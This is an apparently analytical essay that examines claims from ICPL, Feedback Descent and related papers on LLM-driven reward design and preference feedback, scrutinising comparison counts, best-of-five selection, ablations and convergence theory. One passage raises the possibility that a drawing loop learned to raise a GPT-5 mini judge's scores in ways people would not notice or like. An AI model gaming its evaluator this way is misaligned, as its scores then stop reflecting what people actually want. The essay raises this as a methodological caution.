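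Agrawal and colleagues tested a version of GEPA that always revised the prompt with the highest score, and it averaged only 54.9 on Qwen3-8B. In the search they illustrate, it found one improvement early and then used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to refine it. Feedback Descent also builds on its current best prompt, so its average of 62.4 seems surprising. It may avoid getting stuck because it compares prompts on more than three examples at a time, or because it rewrites all the stages together, but we can't tell from the scores which of these matters.

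The scores also do not measure how much the explanations contribute. GEPA's model receives written feedback too, such as a list of the documents that a search failed to find, so the comparison is between two ways of using text. Measuring the explanations' contribution requires running Feedback Descent without them, which Lee and colleagues did on molecules.

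## How many human comparisons does ICPL save?

The main attraction of ICPL is that it asks little of the judge. Yu and colleagues report that it does as well as earlier preference-based methods, or better, with less than a thirtieth of the comparisons. They tested this on nine simulated robot tasks, with a program supplying proxy preferences. (People judged some of the same tasks in separate trials.)

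### Counting the comparisons

One query means that the judge compares two videos and prefers one of them. Picking the best of K videos takes K − 1 queries, since each one eliminates a video. Picking the worst of the remaining K − 1 videos takes K − 2. After N rounds, picking the overall winner from the N round winners takes another N − 1. The total is

Q = N × [(K − 1) + (K − 2)] + (N − 1) = 2N(K − 1) − 1.

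With six videos per round and five rounds, the judge needs nine queries per round and four at the end, which makes 49.

This count slightly overstates how many queries ICPL needs. The worst video of round 5 never goes into a prompt, so the judge could skip the four queries that identify it. The judge could also find the best and worst of six videos in seven queries instead of nine by comparing them in three pairs, then finding the best of the three winners and the worst of the three losers. With both changes, the total falls to 37. In practice, a volunteer watches all six videos and types in two numbers, so a whole experiment takes 11 choices.

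### The rivals and the tasks

Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with three methods that fit a reward model to comparisons while an agent trains on the model's output.

- PrefPPO trains the agent with PPO, the same algorithm that ICPL uses. It asks the judge about pairs of trajectories on which several preference predictors disagree most.
- PEBBLE, which Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel introduced in *PEBBLE* (2021), uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores the agent's past experience and reuses it. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for everything in storage.
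- SURF extends PEBBLE with comparisons that no judge has made. The reward model labels extra pairs itself, and it trains on the labels it is confident about.

In all three methods, the agent first explores as wide a variety of states as possible, so that early comparisons show more than random movement. Each method had a budget of 49, 150, 1,500 or 15,000 comparisons. Once a method had used up its budget, its reward model stopped changing and only the agent continued training.

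The nine tasks come from Isaac Gym.

| Task | Goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Keep a pole upright on a cart | Duration |
| BallBalance | Keep a ball on a table top | Duration |
| Quadcopter | Reach a fixed point and hover near it | Minus the distance to the point |
| Anymal | Make a robot dog follow random velocity commands | Minus the error in velocity |
| Ant, Humanoid | Run as fast as possible | Distance gained per time step |
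| FrankaCabinet | Open a cabinet door | 1 if open, 0 if not |
| ShadowHand, AllegroHand | Turn an object to a target orientation | Successes in a row |

The program acting as proxy judge ranked ICPL's candidates by the scores in the table, but for the rivals it chose whichever trajectory earned more under the detailed reward function that came with the task. Yu and colleagues consider that a more informative signal. They also tried PrefPPO with labels based on the task score, but it remained far behind ICPL, with 3.69 on Ant and 1.87 on Humanoid after 15,000 comparisons. These results are in the appendix to the earlier version of *ICPL*, which has none for PEBBLE or SURF with such labels.

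### Where the "30 times" comes from

The next table shows the best score among the three rival methods at each budget, followed by the scores for ICPL and Eureka.

| Method | Comparisons | Cartpole | Ant | Humanoid | ShadowHand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rival | 49 | 499 | 5.99 | 3.67 | 0.26 |
| Best rival | 150 | 499 | 7.88 | 4.31 | 0.27 |
| Best rival | 1,500 | 499 | 9.36 | 4.08 | 0.26 |
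| Best rival | 15,000 | 499 | 8.54 | 6.16 | 0.32 |
| ICPL | 49 | 499 | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 |
| Eureka | None (uses the true score) | 499 | 10.86 | 9.06 | 11.53 |

Yu and colleagues don't show how they arrived at 30, but 1,500 divided by 49 is 30.6, and on the seven harder tasks ICPL beats every rival that had 1,500 comparisons. It also beats every rival that had 15,000, so the same reasoning would support a figure of about 300. The actual saving is the number of comparisons a rival needs to match ICPL, divided by 49. No rival matched it on these tasks, so the experiment gives only a lower bound, which depends on the budgets the researchers tried.

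On Cartpole and BallBalance, GPT-4 wrote a good enough reward function in the first round, and picking it out of six candidates took five comparisons. The rival methods failed with five comparisons but succeeded with 49, so ICPL reduced the number of comparisons by at most about tenfold.

The rival methods' scores also rise little as the budget grows. On ShadowHand, 300 times as many comparisons raised their best score from 0.26 to 0.32. On FrankaCabinet, PrefPPO did worse with 15,000 comparisons (0.04) than with 1,500 (0.32). A shortage of comparisons can hardly be the main problem, so the number of comparisons saved is an odd measure of ICPL's advantage.

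The rival methods may have done worse partly because of how they were adapted to these tasks. PrefPPO normally learns from short segments of equal length. Because trajectories in Isaac Gym vary in length, Yu and colleagues had the judge compare whole trajectories, which gives the reward model less information about which moments were good. They tried padding the trajectories and cutting them into segments, but this didn't work. They also left out the data augmentation that SURF normally uses. However, they kept Isaac Gym's settings for PPO and soft actor-critic, which its developers had tuned for these tasks.

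Some methods are stronger than the ones ICPL was tested against. Apple's *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* describes REED, an addition to PrefPPO and PEBBLE that lets the reward model learn from everything the agent experiences, including trajectories that nobody has compared. With 50 comparisons on two simulated walking tasks, agents trained with REED reached 83 and 66 per cent of the performance that the true reward function produces, compared with 38 and 21 per cent without REED. Those tasks are not in Isaac Gym, so we can't use the figures to rank REED against ICPL, but they show that a trained reward model can get further on about 50 comparisons than the baselines in ICPL's tests did.

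### What the comparison leaves out

ICPL starts with more information about the task than its rivals do. On ShadowHand, a reward model receives 211 numbers describing the hand and the object at each time step, with no indication of what each number means. It has to learn from comparisons that the object's orientation matters and has a target. ICPL's prompt states the goal in a sentence and includes code with named variables. In an example that Ma and colleagues give for Eureka, two of the variables are called "object_rot" and "goal_rot", and GPT-4 inferred without any human comparisons that it should reward a small difference between them.

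The "30 times" therefore measures the combined effect of the task description, the code, GPT-4's training and the preferences. The preferences may account for a small part of it, since GPT-4 also beats the rivals on six of the seven harder tasks through repeated sampling alone. Yu and colleagues did not run a fairer test that gives a rival the same head start, for example by fitting a reward model starting from a reward function written by GPT-4.

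GPT-4's training data might also have included solutions to these tasks. Ma and colleagues consider this unlikely because Isaac Gym came out around GPT-4's knowledge cutoff of September 2021. The training data therefore can't have included much discussion of Isaac Gym itself, but it probably included similar reward functions, because older simulators had their own versions of Cartpole, Ant and Humanoid.

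ICPL is just as useful despite this, because someone who wants a robot to run can nearly always describe the task, and a method that doesn't use the description wastes the judge's time. But we can't judge from the figure how well a language model learns from preferences.

### The best of 150 policies

The scores in the table are also maximums. While a policy trains, the program measures its task score at regular intervals and keeps the highest value. ICPL's result for one experiment is the highest of these values across six candidates and five rounds. Yu and colleagues run five experiments and report the highest result as the final task score. An ICPL score is therefore the best of 150 policies, while a rival method's score is the best of five, because each of its experiments trains a single policy.

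ICPL's 49 comparisons cover choosing among the 30 policies of one experiment, but not choosing among five experiments. A user who wanted the best of five would need 5 × 49 comparisons and four more to pick the winner, or 249 in total. The competing methods also get five attempts, so this hardly affects the ratio, but taking the best of five does raise the scores above what one experiment would normally achieve.

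If results are normally distributed, the best of five experiments is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so subtracting that amount gives a rough estimate of the average experiment. ICPL's standard deviation is 1.69 on Ant and 0.93 on Humanoid, so its average is about 10.1 on Ant and 8.1 on Humanoid. The same correction lowers the best rival score from 9.36 to about 8.5 on Ant and from 6.16 to about 5.0 on Humanoid. ICPL still leads on both tasks, though its lead on Ant is now fairly small.

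The result on FrankaCabinet looks less secure. ICPL's final score there is 0.9999, the highest of five results with a standard deviation of 0.24. For the results to be that spread out, at least one must have been below 0.6. PEBBLE's best score with 15,000 comparisons was 0.86, so a user who ran ICPL once could end up with a worse policy than PEBBLE's.

In the journal version of *ICPL*, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their metric "intentionally reflects the strongest candidate". They refer readers to an appendix for mean scores, which they describe as consistently better than the rivals'. The appendix to the earlier version gives standard deviations but no means. Averaging the results of the five experiments would avoid selecting the best experiment, but each result would still be the best of 30 policies.

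Training results also vary by chance, and ICPL's winning reward function is scored on the same training run that got it selected, so a lucky run can inflate its score. In Eureka's original experiments, Ma and colleagues guarded against this by training five new policies on the final reward function and reporting the average.

### Does the model need the actual score?

Eureka is a more informative comparison in one respect, because it also uses GPT-4 and the environment's code. But Eureka's prompt includes the true task score, which ICPL's model never receives. Yu and colleagues changed Eureka to produce six working reward functions per round, as ICPL does, and treated Eureka's performance as an approximate upper limit for ICPL.

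ICPL performed about as well as the other method. It scored higher on four tasks, including Ant (12.04 against 10.86), lower on two, including AllegroHand (25.03 against 25.25), and tied on the other three. Every gap is smaller than ICPL's standard deviation on the task, so there is no good evidence that either method is better.

This suggests that the ordering provides most of the information in a score that is useful to the loop. Given the same six candidates, both methods would build on the same one, because the highest-scoring candidate also ranks first. A ranking leaves out only the size of the differences between scores. In the Humanoid trial with five rounds, Eureka's model would have been told that round 3 added 1.8 to the score and round 4 only 0.2, while ICPL's model was told only which code had won. Apparently this made little difference, perhaps because both models also received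 the records of the reward components.

But unlike the other prompt, ICPL's also contains the worst candidate and a history of earlier winners, which may have made up for the missing score. The results also vary a lot. Eureka's standard deviation on AllegroHand is 9.58, so five experiments could easily fail to show a moderate benefit from knowing the score. Adding the score to ICPL's prompt and changing nothing else would show whether it helps.

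### Computing time and the judge's time

Yu and colleagues give the total training time for Humanoid, the most expensive of the nine tasks.

| Method | Hours with 49 comparisons | Hours with 1,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| PrefPPO | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| SURF | 10.3 | 12.5 |
| PEBBLE | 15.5 | 16.6 |
| ICPL | 16.4 | – |

ICPL takes about as long as PEBBLE, even though it trains 30 policies and PEBBLE trains one. ICPL takes more than seven times as long as PrefPPO does with 1,500 comparisons, but PrefPPO scored only 1.33 on Humanoid with that many.

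The hours don't include a person's time, because a program answered every query immediately. Christiano and colleagues' 900 backflip comparisons took less than an hour. At that speed, 1,500 comparisons would take well under two hours and 15,000 about two working days, although whole trajectories take longer to watch than clips of one or two seconds. An ICPL volunteer has far less to judge, but must come back after each round of training, over two to three days. ICPL therefore saves the most when each judgment is expensive, for example because only a specialist can make it. When judging is quick and cheap, the inconvenience of waiting between rounds may outweigh the benefit of making fewer comparisons.

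## Do preferences improve on direct prompting and repeated sampling?

Instead of going through five rounds of feedback, someone who wants a running robot could ask a language model for 30 reward functions at once, train a policy on each, and keep the one that looks best. Finding the best of 30 videos takes 29 comparisons, 20 fewer than ICPL needs, and the judge never has to wait for another round. Feedback is therefore worthwhile only if it leads to a better result. Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with this kind of repeated sampling, and Lee and colleagues compared Feedback Descent with direct prompting in their drawing experiment.

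### What luck can achieve

The best score so far cannot fall, so it tends to rise during any search, even if the model learns nothing. The table gives the expected best score among independent candidates drawn from a normal distribution, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Candidates so far | 1 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best | 0 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.04 |

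These numbers come from chance alone, though they look like a learning curve that flattens out. The effect doesn't depend on the normal distribution. If all 30 candidates come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best one has an 80% chance of being among the 24 from rounds 2 to 5.

In the first round of a Humanoid trial with a volunteer, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote six reward functions without any feedback. The earlier version of *ICPL* reports scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94. Direct prompting would therefore score about 2.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2, while the best of the six scored 5.94. The expected best of 30 draws from a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation is about 7.3. The policy that the volunteer chose after five rounds of feedback scored 6.98. Six scores are too few for a precise forecast, and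 7.3 could be off by a point or two, but the rise from 5.94 to 6.98 is no evidence that the feedback worked.

The best score within each new round is a better guide. Without learning, it would stay at about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean in every round, which is about 5.6 here. The volunteer's choices in rounds 2 to 5 scored between 6.07 and 6.98, so the later reward functions were probably better on average than the first six, though selection alone could still explain this.

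### ICPL against independent attempts

Yu and colleagues call their version of repeated sampling OpenLoop. GPT-4 writes 30 reward functions per experiment, as in ICPL, but gets no feedback on any of them. The final task score is again the best result of five experiments, which for OpenLoop means the best of 150 independent attempts. Standard deviations across the five experiments are in brackets.

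| Task | OpenLoop | ICPL |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 499 (0) | 499 (0) |
| BallBalance | 499 (0) | 499 (0) |
| Quadcopter | −0.041 (0.32) | −0.020 (0.09) |
| Anymal | −0.016 (0.50) | −0.007 (0.35) |
| Ant | 9.35 (2.34) | 12.04 (1.69) |
| Humanoid | 8.31 (1.63) | 9.23 (0.93) |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.9999 (0.22) | 0.9999 (0.24) |
| ShadowHand | 9.48 (2.44) | 13.23 (1.88) |
| AllegroHand | 23.88 (7.91) | 25.03 (3.72) |

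ICPL scored higher on six tasks and the same on three. If the two methods were equally good, ICPL would win all six untied tasks only one time in 64, so it probably has an advantage.

The size of the advantage is less certain. On Quadcopter and Anymal, the gaps are much smaller than the standard deviations. Yu and colleagues report an average improvement of 27.4 per cent over OpenLoop on five of the tasks, but Quadcopter contributes the most to that average, because a difference of 0.02 in distance counts as a 52 per cent improvement. Without Quadcopter, the average is 21 per cent.

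On the other hand, taking the best of five experiments favors OpenLoop, because its results vary more. Subtracting 1.16 standard deviations from each best score, as before, gives rough averages of 6.6 for OpenLoop and 10.1 for ICPL on Ant, 6.6 and 11.0 on ShadowHand, and 6.4 and 8.1 on Humanoid. The gaps on Ant and ShadowHand are around three times their standard errors, and the gap on Humanoid is about twice its standard error. For someone who can run only one experiment, ICPL's advantage may therefore be larger than it is in the published scores.

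Yu and colleagues also compared the methods on the humanoid's jump, which has no score. OpenLoop produced 36 reward functions in each of five experiments, and a volunteer chose the best video. Another 20 volunteers saw this video and one from ICPL in random order, and 17 preferred ICPL's. They apparently all judged the same two videos, so the vote is good evidence that this ICPL jump looks more human than the OpenLoop one, but not of how often ICPL would win if someone repeated both procedures.

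The jump does point to an advantage of working in rounds: the judge can choose a candidate for its promise. In the ICPL trial, the volunteer first chose the failed two-legged attempt, and by the fifth and sixth rounds the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body to jump. That first choice would be worthless in OpenLoop, which ends with the judge's choice.

### Removing parts of the feedback

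Yu and colleagues removed parts of the prompt in stages to find out which ones matter. They first removed the reward traces of earlier winners, then the descriptions of how those winners differed, and finally the bad example. The last version keeps only the good example and its component values. Its judge doesn't have to find the worst video, so this version needs 29 comparisons, the same number as OpenLoop.

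| Task | Full ICPL | No traces | No traces or differences | Good example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.020 | −0.034 (0.05) | −0.022 (0.14) | −0.014 (0.03) |
| Anymal | −0.007 | −0.387 (0.26) | −0.009 (0.38) | −0.014 (0.42) |
| Ant | 12.04 | 10.50 (0.45) | 10.53 (0.39) | 11.97 (0.71) |
| Humanoid | 9.23 | 8.34 (0.60) | 9.42 (2.10) | 8.21 (2.88) |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.9999 | 0.9999 (0.25) | 1.0000 (0.18) | 0.5129 (0.06) |
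| ShadowHand | 13.23 | 10.77 (2.30) | 11.63 (1.25) | 13.66 (1.83) |
| AllegroHand | 25.03 | 25.64 (9.46) | 23.74 (8.80) | 25.39 (3.42) |

With only the good example, the loop scored slightly higher than full ICPL on Quadcopter, ShadowHand and AllegroHand, and almost the same on Ant. Yu and colleagues found the largest improvements over OpenLoop on Ant and ShadowHand. The loop keeps practically all of that improvement with only the good example, so the gain on these two tasks doesn't depend on the bad example or the history.

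The same version did worse on Humanoid and FrankaCabinet. The drop on Humanoid is about 1.0, well within the standard deviation of 2.88, so it could be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for FrankaCabinet, because the best of five experiments opened the door in only about half of the simulated cabinets, and the small standard deviation means that all five ended up at a similar level. Yet OpenLoop solved this task, and Yu and colleagues left it out of their human trials because GPT-4 could solve it without feedback. Perhaps each experiment began with a mediocre reward function and did worse by repeatedly editing the winner than OpenLoop did by starting afresh every time.

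The last two columns differ only in whether they include the bad example and its component values. Removing them raised the score on four tasks and lowered it on three. This comparison matters because the bad example can only inform the model. The results show no consistent benefit from including it, though it may have rescued FrankaCabinet.

Yu and colleagues conclude from the second column that the traces are important. But when they removed the descriptions of differences along with the traces, the score went back up on six of the seven tasks, and almost completely recovered on Anymal. The descriptions may mislead the model when it has no traces to check them against. A simpler explanation is that five experiments per version are too few. Yu and colleagues mention the large variance and mark the top two results for each task instead of one.

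They also write that OpenLoop "performs the worst", but this is true only on Quadcopter, Ant and ShadowHand. On each of the other four tasks, at least one version with feedback scored lower than OpenLoop.

### Does the verdict inform the model?

The ablations don't show what makes the loop work, because they never test two of its changes from OpenLoop separately. Even in the smallest version, the model edits the judge's favourite instead of writing from scratch and also receives the component values.

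In the earlier version of *ICPL*, Yu and colleagues ask whether the language model is "actually performing preference learning". They argue that fairly steady improvement suggests it is, rather than searching randomly. Such improvement is evidence against independent sampling, but it could also occur if preferences only selected which code to edit. The journal version of *ICPL* instead asks the narrower question of whether reward functions can improve "via preference feedback". The evidence supports that claim better, because selecting code to edit is one way of using preference feedback.

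One control is to shuffle the labels, so that the program picks two of the six reward functions at random and calls one good and the other bad. If the scores stayed the same, the judge's choices would be contributing nothing. If the scores fell, we would know that the choices matter but not why. The prompt tells the model to edit the function labeled good, so shuffling would both change which function the model edits and remove the information the labels carry about the judge's preferences.

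Two narrower controls would separate them. In the first, the program would pick the good example at random but describe it neutrally, to see how much the choice of starting code matters. In the second, the model would always edit the true winner, but the program would replace the bad example with a random one of the other five. Any loss in the second case would come from poorer information about the judge, because the starting code would be as good as before. Yu and colleagues ran neither of these, although proxy preferences would keep the cost modest. (Lee and colleagues did try shuffled feedback on molecules, where it was the explanations they shuffled.)

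### Loops and sampling in other fields

Other researchers have run stricter controls, but on loops that used measured results instead of preferences. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model could repeatedly revise a prediction model and the rule for choosing what to measure next, across 36 laboratory assays. One control replaced its edits with random ones, and another allowed it a single recommendation. The full loop had no detectable advantage over either control at ranking candidates. It did better than random edits on 20 of the 36 assays, and the average difference was −0.008 on a transformed correlation scale (95 per cent confidence interval −0.034 to 0.018). Without the controls, the loop's results could easily have been mistaken for evidence that feedback helped, although the comparison doesn't prove that feedback was useless.

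Results for computer code are mixed. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares systems in which a language model repeatedly modifies and recombines earlier programs with independent sampling and with a basic loop that shows the model some earlier programs that ran successfully. In every setting, at least one of the two simpler methods matched or beat the more elaborate system on the same budget. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) counters that the simple methods don't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two leading systems, and that they do worse in the three domains it covers.

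In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), a feedback loop consistently beat sampling at the same budget when language models tried to make low-level code run faster. One suggested reason is that many small corrections work better than one big change. The sampling method merged its attempts into one final candidate, so it wasn't quite the same as keeping the best attempt. Feedback steered the model well in a programming language it knew thoroughly, but made its output unstable in a less familiar one. ICPL should resemble the familiar case, since its reward functions are short pieces of ordinary Python.

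### Drawings against a direct answer

In the drawing experiment, Lee and colleagues combined five styles, each with its own rubric, with four subjects. With direct prompting, the model had to produce its single best design, while Feedback Descent had five rounds. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that Feedback Descent won in the harder of two set-ups, where the direct prompt included the judge's criteria.

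| Subject | Ink wash | Minimalist | Realistic | Arcade | Stained glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City skyline | 50.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88.9 |
| Mushroom | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94.1 |
| Robot | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 | 100 |
| Unicorn | 89.5 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 | 80.0 |

The average win rate is about 94 per cent, and 13 of the 20 results are 100 per cent. In the easier set-up, which starts from drawings made without the criteria, Feedback Descent won every comparison in 19 combinations and 83.3 per cent in the other. That result is less informative because the judge's comments gradually reveal the criteria, which would give the loop an advantage even if it did nothing else well.

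Lee and colleagues don't say how many comparisons each percentage is based on. A win rate of 93.8 per cent needs at least 16 comparisons (15 wins), and 89.5 needs at least 19, but 88.9 could be eight wins out of nine, 80.0 four out of five, and 50.0 one out of two. Even 20 wins out of 20 would leave some doubt, since a method with a true win rate of 86 per cent would win all 20 about one time in 20.

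How an evaluation handles the order of the pictures also affects the percentages. Asking the judge about each pair in both orders shows whether it always favours the first picture, but discarding pairs with conflicting verdicts also removes the close calls.

The effect can be large. Suppose the judge prefers the Feedback Descent drawing with probability *q* in either order, and the two verdicts are independent. Among the comparisons that count, Feedback Descent then wins

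q² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

If *q* is 0.8, this comes to 0.64 / 0.68, or 94 per cent. A judge that favoured Feedback Descent four times out of five could therefore produce the average in the table. Two verdicts on the same pair are unlikely to be fully independent, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

A more serious problem is that Feedback Descent gets many more attempts. If a consistent judge picks the best of *n* independent drawings and compares it with one more, the chosen drawing wins with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), because each of the *n* + 1 drawings is equally likely to be the best. A starting drawing and five challengers make six drawings, so the best of them would win 86 per cent of the time without any feedback. Lee and colleagues start with a set of drawings, so the real number is higher. With 17 drawings, it would be 94 per cent. The drawing experiment has no repeated-sampling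 baseline, although the molecule experiment does.

How far this explains the result depends on what Feedback Descent was compared with, and the paper is unclear about that. The table's caption describes a comparison with direct prompting that includes the rubric. The main text adds that in this set-up the loop starts from the strongest of the direct drawings, as chosen by the judge. If the final comparison is with those drawings, a few more random attempts would beat them much less often, and 94 per cent is more impressive. But the loop could then hardly lose, because a new drawing replaces the current best only if it wins. The 50 per cent for the city skyline in ink wash might simply mean that the loop made no progress.

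GPT-5 mini, the judge that scores the final drawings, also wrote the comments that guided them. This is fair if the aim is to satisfy that judge, but it would be a problem if the model had learned to raise its scores in ways that a person wouldn't notice or like. Lee and colleagues report no human ratings of the drawings. Asking the judge in both orders doesn't help with this, since it could favor the same quirk each time.

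Lee and colleagues explain the result by a "generator-verifier gap", meaning that the model is better at judging drawings than at producing them. Even with the exact rubric in its prompt, it draws worse than it does after several rounds of feedback. This explanation is plausible for SVG. A model that can state the right proportions for a unicorn may still misplace the curves, because it writes coordinates without seeing the picture. The judge sees the rendered image and can point out that the legs are detached from the body.

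But if judging is easier than drawing, repeated sampling should work well too, because it also relies on the judge to find the best attempt. The difference in difficulty explains why a judge is useful, but not why its verdicts should go back into the prompt. The loop's drawings may also have improved only because someone had looked at the rendered image. Letting the model see and revise its own drawing, without a competing drawing or a verdict, would test that.

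## What does an explanation add to a bare preference?

When a judge prefers one drawing of a unicorn to another, the model can only guess what was wrong with the loser unless the judge also explains, for example, that the legs need to be connected to the body. Lee and colleagues built Feedback Descent on this advantage of explanations and support it with a mathematical argument and an experiment on molecules, but both compare explanations with rather weak alternatives.

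### How much a ranking can tell the model

A volunteer who names the best and worst of six videos supplies at most 4.9 bits of information, or 24.5 bits over five rounds. Choosing the overall winner from the five finalists adds at most 2.3 bits, for a maximum of about 27 bits in a full ICPL experiment. The model receives at most 19.6 of these bits, because only the first four rankings go back into its prompt.

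A short explanation doesn't necessarily carry much more information than a ranking. Suppose a judge can name any one of 20 features of a jump and ask for more or less of it. That makes 40 possible comments, or 5.3 bits, which is hardly more than one round of ranking provides. But the comment states what to change, whereas with a ranking the model has to infer this by comparing two whole reward functions.

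An explanation can also mention something that no candidate does. If all six humanoids jump with straight knees, no ranking of them can show that the judge wants bent knees. The model would have to try bent knees by chance before a ranking could favor them, whereas a judge who can write can ask for them.

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) calculated how much different kinds of feedback can shorten a search. In their example, a learner must find a hidden solution with L steps and S options per step. A four-wheel combination lock with ten digits per wheel is a problem of this kind, with L = 4 and S = 10. The table gives their results, ignoring constant factors, and the corresponding numbers for the lock.

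| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Lock with 4 wheels and 10 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S<sup>L</sup> | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 40 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 4 |
| The whole solution | 1 | 1 |

The drop from 10,000 to 40 overstates what an explanation adds to a preference, because the first row describes a pass-or-fail reward, which is much less informative than a preference. Suppose a judge says only which of two codes has more correct digits, or that they tie. Someone could turn one wheel at a time, keep every change the judge prefers, and have the right code after at most 36 comparisons. With a judge who instead names the first wrong wheel, they would need up to 37 attempts. On this lock, a preference is as useful as that kind of explanation, and an explanation does much better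 only if it gives the correct digit.

The savings also depend on three assumptions that Xu and colleagues make: the learner can check whether feedback fits a given theory of the task, the correct theory is among those it considers, and the feedback is right on average. If the feedback is unrelated to the task, such as random text, the learner cannot solve the problem, however long the feedback is.

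### What the convergence theory assumes

Lee and colleagues' own argument takes the comparison with gradient descent literally. They treat a candidate as a point z in a continuous space with d dimensions, and its quality as a function r(z). Each explanation supplies a direction, and the model moves a short way in that direction. They make three assumptions:

- The slope of r changes gradually. The constant L limits how fast.
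- There are no false peaks. Wherever a candidate falls short of the best possible quality, there is an upward slope, and half its square is at least μ times the remaining gap.
- Explanations point uphill on average. The average direction is α times the true gradient, and the variance of the errors is at most σ² times the square of the slope.

With a suitable step size, the expected gap after one step is then

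new gap ≤ (1 − μα² / (L(α² + σ²))) × old gap.

The next table works this out for L/μ = 10 and α = 1.

| Explanations | σ² | Gap left after one step | Steps to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect directions | 0 | 90% | 7 |
| Imprecise directions | 3 | 97.5% | 28 |
| One random dimension out of 20 | 19 | 99.5% | 139 |

The number of dimensions, d, doesn't appear in the formula, so perfect directions halve the gap in seven steps whether there are 20 dimensions or 20,000. Lee and colleagues contrast this with drawing N random candidates and keeping the best, where the expected gap shrinks only in proportion to N<sup>−2/d</sup>. In 20 dimensions, halving the gap this way takes 2<sup>10</sup> (about 1,000) times as many candidates, so a search that had drawn 100 would need about 100,000 more.

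In the last row of the table, Lee and colleagues consider explanations that each reveal the slope along only one randomly chosen dimension. Then σ² is d − 1, and the number of steps grows in proportion to d. A comment about a unicorn's legs is closer to this case than to a full gradient, since it leaves out every other feature. A judge who picks out the worst flaw should do better than one who comments on a random feature, but the "dimension-free" advantage requires explanations that cover every feature at once.

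The other assumptions are also hard to meet with text. The model would have to change the candidate by exactly the right amount, but a drawing's legs are either attached or not. Errors would have to shrink as the candidate approached the best possible one, although small flaws are harder to describe than large ones. The proof also doesn't use preferences, because the model takes every step whether or not the judge prefers the result. Lee and colleagues describe these results as motivation, not as guarantees for text.

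### Searching by comparison alone

Lee and colleagues prove that random search and grid search, which tries evenly spaced points, slow down exponentially as the search space grows. They write that methods relying on scores or preferences slow down this way too, but that isn't generally true of adaptive methods, which use earlier results to decide where to look next. A loop that edits the winner is adaptive. Random search is a poor stand-in for learning from preferences because it ignores all earlier candidates when it picks a new one.

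Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied how fast a program can find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function if it can only learn which of two points is lower. Their method adjusts one coordinate at a time. If the answers are equally reliable for every pair, the error falls exponentially with the square root of the number of comparisons per dimension. If the answers become less reliable as the two points get closer in value, as they do under the Bradley-Terry model, the error falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T after T comparisons. Halving the error then takes four times as many comparisons, regardless of the number of dimensions. Adding dimensions raises the number of comparisons needed to reach a given error, but not exponentially.

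Jamieson and colleagues also found that with noisy numerical scores, the error can't fall faster than 1/√T. This fits the finding that ICPL did about as well with rankings as Eureka did with the true score. Feedback that gives a direction does help. With noisy gradients, the error falls in proportion to 1/T, so halving it takes only twice as many steps.

A newer method is almost Feedback Descent with the explanations taken out. El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, start from the current best point, make a random change, ask for one comparison, and keep the change if it wins. The function doesn't have to be bowl-shaped. To bring the average slope down to ε, the method needs a number of comparisons proportional to

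k / (p²ε²),

where the judge is right with probability ½ + p, and k is the number of directions that affect the outcome. This can be far smaller than the total number of dimensions. A drawing may contain hundreds of coordinates, for example, while the judge cares about ten properties of the picture. The method doesn't need to know which directions matter, because changes in the others make no difference to the comparison.

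For well-behaved functions and a judge who makes no mistakes, El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues list an earlier result in which the number of comparisons needed to halve the gap is proportional to k. Explanations that give a full direction remove that factor. In a problem with 20 relevant dimensions, they might therefore reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of about 20, far less than 1,000, while explanations that each cover one random dimension might not reduce it at all. These are rough estimates because the constants differ between methods. None of these results is about language models, whose edits are much better than random changes even without an explanation. A bare preference should therefore be more useful to a language model than it is in the theory, so only an experiment can show what explanations add in practice.

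### The molecule experiment

Lee and colleagues ran that kind of experiment on DOCKSTRING, a benchmark that simulates how well small molecules bind to proteins. The score combines two predictions:

score = −Vina − 10 × (1 − QED)

Vina is the predicted binding energy, usually between −3 and −12, with lower values meaning stronger binding. QED rates how much a molecule resembles a drug, from 0 to 1. The first molecule in the Stanford AI Lab blog post has a Vina score of −6.8 and a QED of 0.824, so its overall score is 6.8 − 1.76, or about 5.0. The heart medicine it is compared with binds better, at −7.1, but its QED of 0.714 lowers its overall score to 4.2.

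The search starts from three simple molecules (acetamide, pentane and benzene). Lee and colleagues ran it on six proteins and compared the full system with three reduced versions. The first sampled molecules without any feedback and kept the best. The second told the model only whether its newest molecule was better than the previous candidate. The third kept all the feedback but shuffled it, so each piece described the wrong molecules.

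| Protein | Full feedback | Preference only | No feedback | Shuffled feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADRB1 | 10.623 | 5.863 | 6.190 | 6.604 |
| PGR | 9.615 | 8.779 | 8.619 | 8.385 |
| PPARA | 9.919 | 8.507 | 8.230 | 8.276 |
| PPARG | 10.187 | 7.998 | 8.633 | 6.780 |
| CDK2 | 9.803 | 9.439 | 8.300 | 8.793 |
| F2 | 9.300 | 8.420 | 8.793 | 7.993 |
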